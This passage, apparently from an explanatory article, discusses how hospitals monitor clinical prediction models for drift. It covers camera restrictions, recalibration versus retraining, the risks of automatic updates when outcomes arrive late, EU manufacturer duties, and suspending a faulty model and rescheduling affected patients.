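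A hospital can restrict the model to known cameras before patient outcomes are available. *From validation to public health impact* cites a review of 34 real-world studies of diabetic retinopathy screening in which camera type explained part of the variation in accuracy. Patients photographed on other cameras can return to their usual appointments while the hospital investigates.

Whether to recalibrate or retrain a model depends on which part of it has failed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes a change in the average risk from a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome. In its data from Polish intensive care units, the model's ranking and calibration slope stayed stable over time while the average risk changed, so correcting the average predicted risk would have been enough.

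Automatic updating suits models whose outcomes are known quickly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that predicted survival over 28 days. The system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 new patients, and updated the models when the error passed a threshold. If an eye hospital enrolled 2,000 patients a year for a two-year forecast, the latest 2,000 with known outcomes would have been photographed two to three years earlier. An automatic update could then fit the model to circumstances that no longer apply, or to outcomes that successful treatment had changed.

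*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking model drift and technical stability, and makes the organisations that adopt the product responsible for the safety of the clinical workflow. Koch and colleagues write that EU rules require the manufacturer to investigate the cause of a detected shift and reassess the balance of benefits and risks. If the manufacturer decides that corrective action is necessary, it must also inform the authorities.

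A hospital can stop using a model without waiting for the manufacturer. The named clinical lead should suspend it immediately if patients may be in danger, even if nobody has tried the milder responses. Staff then have to use the prediction log to find every patient whose next appointment was delayed by the faulty forecasts, and bring those appointments forward.
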